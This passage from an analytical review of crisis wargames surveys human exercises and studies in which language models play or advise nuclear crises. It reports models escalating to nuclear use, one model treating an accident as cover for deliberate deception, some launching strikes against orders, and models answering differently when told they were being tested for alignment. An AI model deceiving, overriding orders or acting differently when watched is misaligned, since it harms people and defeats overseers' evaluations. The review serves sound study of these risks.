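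In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) argues that the debate pays too much attention to fully autonomous weapons. He wants researchers to run many more experimental games in which people get AI advice during a nuclear crisis. He worries mainly that such advice could change how leaders see their options, how confident they feel and how long they take to decide. The false report in spring 2026 about a Chinese ship's cargo suggests that he is right to worry. A game about such errors would have to give players advice that is sometimes wrong and record whether they notice, much as Horowitz and Kahn did with pictures of aircraft.

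### Which results conflict

The table compares the decisions that players faced in these games.

| Game | Size | What players had to decide | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND, published in 2020 | One game | How to use autonomous forces against a rival that also had them | Attacks on uncrewed targets led to a missile attack on two fleets |
| Lin-Greenberg, described in 2019 | Seven teams, 28 players | How to respond to the loss of one aircraft | Teams recommended strikes only if a crew had died |
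| CSIS, 2023 | Two exercises, 29 players | How to respond to a rival whose use of AI they did or did not understand | Those who did not understand it chose heavier strikes in the last round |
| Tarraf and colleagues, 2020 | Two games | How to use robotic vehicles in a land battle | Players often used them as bait |
| Hoover, autumn 2025 | Several groups in one session | Whether to switch on an AI defence system, and with how much autonomy | All groups kept a person in the loop |

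RAND and Lin-Greenberg seem to disagree about whether uncrewed forces cause escalation, but they studied different decisions. RAND's players used autonomous forces throughout a crisis, and somebody had to decide how the machines would act. Lin-Greenberg's machines made no decisions, and his players only had to react after a person had shot one down.

The two games agree fairly well where they overlap. In both, people reacted much more strongly to the loss of a crew than to the loss of a machine. When China sank an uncrewed cargo ship in RAND's game, Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt submarines but did not immediately kill anyone. When they later sank a crewed submarine, China responded with a full-scale missile attack.

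RAND's game differed in that it continued after the first loss. Restraint ended when China attacked uncrewed aircraft as well, and Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks to have this effect. In an invented example, shooting down a drone has a 10% chance of setting off serious retaliation, and shooting down a crewed aircraft has a 50% chance. If a rival shoots down seven drones because each one seems safe to attack, the chance of serious retaliation is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. That is slightly higher than for a single crewed aircraft, even if the chance per drone does not rise with repeated attacks. Nobody knows how many more attacks drones attract.

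In RAND's game, Japan and the United States switched to full autonomy to look determined, while Hoover's players refused it even when they were close to war. The type of weapon may explain this difference. RAND's missile defences, operating during an exercise, would mostly shoot at missiles, whereas Hoover's system could fire on a ship full of people. RAND's players could also use full autonomy as a threat without expecting anything to happen, but Hoover's players had already seen shots fired at a helicopter and had to assume that the system would soon be choosing targets.

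## Simulated crises played by language models

RAND played its game once, and Lin-Greenberg had only seven teams. Running a game with language models is much easier than recruiting officers. League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimate that models can play hundreds of games in hours, while people need months to play dozens. Researchers can also read what a model writes before each move, whereas ministers rarely explain their decisions in writing during a crisis.

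Language models may also come to advise commanders. Drinkall lists American contracts from 2024 and 2025, including Thunderforge, a planning system that Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril are building for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The Pentagon wants it to draft operations plans and try them out in automated wargames. An officer who receives such a draft would want to know whether the model behind it tends to recommend force. (A model "chooses" a move in these studies only in the sense that its output names one.)

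### The first experiments

Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early study in 2024, with models that newer ones have since replaced. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the study's five models chose from 27 options, ranging from negotiating to starting a war, in simulated 14-day crises. All five escalated at first, in no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers. Fujimoto and Benz add that peaceful moves outnumbered escalatory ones and that violent or nuclear moves were rare.

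In *Human vs. Machine*, also from 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people. Their 214 experts formed 48 teams and played a version of the Hoover Institution's Taiwan crisis. In the first move, each team recommended a response to the Chinese militia boats and rules for using the new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. Before the second move, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire caused casualties among the militia. The team then had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

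Three OpenAI models separately played the same game, 80 times per set-up. In each game, the model wrote the whole discussion among six imaginary team members and then chose for them. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. This is a generous measure of agreement, because with 48 human teams the researchers were likely to detect only differences roughly as large as 50% against 75%.

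All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets automatically. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, although avoiding escalation was one of them.

The simulated team members hardly ever disagreed, even when the prompt told them to. Describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. A commander who asked one of these models to simulate a debate among six advisers would have got the same opinion from each of them.

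Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a significant effect on the experts' choices, although both should matter to anyone deciding how far to trust a weapon.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers. State Alpha had more and better nuclear weapons, while State Beta had the larger army. They loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

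Payne wrote seven scenarios: a test of an alliance, two challenges by a rising power, a race for minerals, a feared first strike, a threat to the regime and a standoff like the one over Berlin. Each turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to judge.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It chose a signal, meaning what it would say it intended, and an action, which could be different.

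Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, eight of them concessions, which were described to them in words without numbers. Nuclear-level actions, even signalling, carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

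| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached the level of a nuclear strike | Reached the level of threatening cities | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

The wins leave out games in which a model played itself, but the percentages include them.

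Payne's most quoted result is that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. That figure covers every action at or above a limited nuclear strike on the escalation scale, and two of the higher actions are threats to destroy cities, so actual use may have been less common. In the one remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

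All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which the side striking first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe action it had chosen.

When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. In the middle of the escalation scale, where nuclear moves begin, it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time, and its opponents did not adjust. GPT-5.2 mostly signalled restraint and acted with restraint. It lost every game against another model when there was no deadline. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time.

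No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. Threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves.

The accidents are relevant to whether Belmar should believe Astria when it says "it was a malfunction". A model could have told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, but some treated the confusion as an opportunity. Claude wrote that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". A government that reasoned this way would give its rival good reason to doubt its next honest explanation.

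### What deadlines do

GPT-5.2 reached the level of a nuclear strike in all of its games with a deadline and in 17% of its games without one. In one game with a deadline, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns. On the 19th it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident escalated them to all-out war.

The deadline may not be the only cause, because Payne used different scenarios for games with and without deadlines, and the ones with deadlines were more alarming. In the first-strike scenario, success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in the one about regime survival, "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

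Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play 320 games in which each side repeatedly chose to attack or do nothing. Any attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player were attacking while the other did nothing, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Every game could last up to ten rounds, but only some players were told this.

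| Version | Games ending in war |
| --- | --- |
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send public messages, unknown length | 42.5% |

Standard game theory predicts the 100% result. In the tenth and last round, attacking is better whatever the other side does. If both players expect an attack in that round, restraint in the ninth gains them nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. A model that attacks here may simply be solving the game it was given.

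More encouragingly, messages made war less common, even though they were not binding and did not change the payoffs. This gives some support to the case for hotlines, although language models may take written promises more seriously than rival governments do.

### When model players avoided war

In League and Dawson's simulated border dispute between two nuclear powers, the players went no further than nuclear demonstrations until one side had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson had expected escalation after reading Rivera and Payne.

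They suggest that escalation may come from a game's goals rather than from the models, though they don't claim that their few runs show this.

They propose playing one scenario with one fixed version of a model and separately varying whether players choose moves from a menu or write their own, and whether the game assigns goals or lets players set them. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. With 400 runs, half of them using a menu, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 36% in the share of runs with nuclear use. This would be cheap, yet nobody seems to have done it before drawing conclusions about what the models are like.

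### One model, very different results

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on short written scenarios. The 76 scenarios about escalation each had five possible answers, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. In these scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers but threatened it in 8 to 22%. The study comes from CSIS and Scale AI, one of the companies building Thunderforge.

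*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found almost the opposite. Nine models each advised a country on the final move of a game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt said the country's leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians or ethics. Five of the nine models recommended a nuclear launch in most runs, even when their side was already far ahead.

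GPT-5.2 took part in all three nuclear studies, so its results show how much the design matters.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real state in a single written crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 17% of games (including threats to cities) |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state for 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games (including threats to cities) |
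| Touchent | Choose the last move against a defenceless opponent | 93 to 100% of runs |

Part of the gap arises because a long game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn, or roughly 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98^31) would include it. The rest of the gap must come from the model's instructions and the game's rewards.

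### Weighing the explanations

The scoring probably explains much of Payne's result, and a model that never conceded may just have been playing well. The side that escalated further gained territory, and territory decided who won. Forces suffered losses, but deaths did not affect the outcome. A threat against cities had its full effect on territory only after a player had crossed the line into nuclear use, which gave players a reason to cross it.

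The instructions given to the models also encourage escalation. In an alliance scenario, Payne warned the models that backing down would set off "a cascade of defections". League and Dawson's players found peaceful solutions until one received a goal that required winning. Jensen and colleagues told the models that the state's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as an option, but this significantly increased nuclear threats and use in only three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points. Alarming language alone may therefore have less effect than an instruction to win.

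A lack of peaceful choices on the menu is a weaker explanation. Payne's models had eight concessions to choose from and never chose one. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to some escalation questions, models picked it 19% of the time. Across all the nuclear topics they tested, most of the alternatives models proposed were close to a listed option, often with conditions attached. But a real negotiation consists largely of conditional offers, such as withdrawing one ship if the other side withdraws one too, and a menu of single moves leaves these out.

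In Touchent's English prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended a launch when its side was level or ahead, while GPT-5.2 always did. Both models had the same instructions, so the difference presumably comes from how their developers built and trained them. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom League and Dawson quote, blame training text that contains much more about deterrence theory and coercion than about de-escalation. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 cautious until it faced certain defeat. Outsiders cannot easily test either explanation because the companies do not publish their training data.

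The language in which a model reasons may affect whether it launches. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 93% of runs if an English prompt told it to reason in English, but in 37% if the prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Touchent's suggested explanation, that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons carries memories of the victims, is plausible but unproven. These rates are also fragile. With no instruction about language, the English prompt led to a launch in only 40% of runs, so adding the instruction to reason in English, which had nothing to do with war, more than doubled the rate.

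Models often write fluent reasoning, but it may not explain their decisions. In one of Touchent's conditions, Claude launched in 1 of the 13 runs in which its reasoning used moral language and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not. The same process produced both the words and the decision, so the words may not have caused the restraint. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what else had happened. Better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic actions in a 2025 study of 12 newer models by Xu and colleagues, which Fujimoto and Benz describe, and some models launched nuclear strikes against orders.

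On this evidence, a game's design probably affects how often models escalate more than their training does, though training explains much of why models behave differently within the same game. Payne's 95% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would recommend nuclear use to a real government.

### Harsher choices as a crisis goes on

Models also tend to choose harsher actions later in a simulation. Drinkall scored each possible strike for expected harm to civilians, and the average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. All three models sometimes attacked civilian objects. Llama 3.1 did so 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 2.5 did so 0.90 times, so an armed force's choice of model affects how much legal risk it accepts.

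*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four simulations, three about international tensions and one about a wildfire. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33% in the second. Agreement may have fallen partly because the wildfire simulation, where models and students agreed most, had no second round. Each student group also made each decision only once, so nobody knows how often two student groups would have agreed with each other.

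Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models' explanations stayed mostly cooperative in tone and often mentioned stability and coordination. A minister who skims the explanation could miss how severe the recommended action is.

### What this means for someone taking advice

A commander should ask a model the same question more than once. Jensen and colleagues put every question to every model five times, with the answer options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. A commander who asks only once can't see this variation. But consistent advice isn't necessarily good. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

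The commander also needs to see the prompt. If a staff officer wrote in it that the dispute must end on favourable terms by Friday, the advice may reflect that wording as much as the situation at sea. Staff can check for this by running the question again without the deadline, and with the aim of avoiding war, to see whether the recommendation changes.

Asking a model to play the adversary is risky too. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% of the time when advising the United States in otherwise identical situations. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. But if the model exaggerates those differences, a government could prepare for an attack that its rival is not planning, and the rival might see those preparations as a threat.

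Safety tests may mislead when the model is told that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt included a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answer for 17 of the 20 models without that sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 with it. An armed force that mentions the test in its prompts may therefore approve a model that gives quite different advice in use.

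### A person and a model together

Even an accurate measurement of a model's advice would not show how a leader uses it. Suppose a leader acting alone would wrongly order a strike in 50 of 1,000 crises, and a model would wrongly recommend a strike in 100 of them. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 5 crises, only the leader in 45, and only the model in 95. The number of wrong strikes then depends on what the leader does when the two disagree.

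| What the leader does | Wrong strikes in 1,000 crises |
| --- | --- |
| Ignores the model | 50 |
| Gives way half the time | 75 |
| Gives way 80% of the time if the model advises restraint, but 10% if it advises a strike | About 24 |
| Always follows the model | 100 |

The model in this invented example is a worse judge than the leader, but it can either halve or double the leader's mistakes. A simulation in which the model plays alone measures only the last row. The third row looks best partly because the table omits crises in which a strike would be right. A leader who almost never accepts advice to strike would get more of those wrong.

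In practice, the leader's and the model's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since both would often rely on the same faulty intelligence. Automation bias could push the result towards the last row. The model could also affect the decision without open disagreement, by leaving an option off the list it gives the leader.

None of these studies tested how people make decisions when a model advises them. The experts in *Human vs. Machine* and the students in Solopova and colleagues' study played separately from the models. A better experiment would give half the teams a model adviser and compare their decisions with those of the other half. With 48 teams, as many as Lamparth and colleagues had, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in escalation from 25% to 65%. Detecting smaller effects would take many more teams, and models cannot replace the human experts on those teams.
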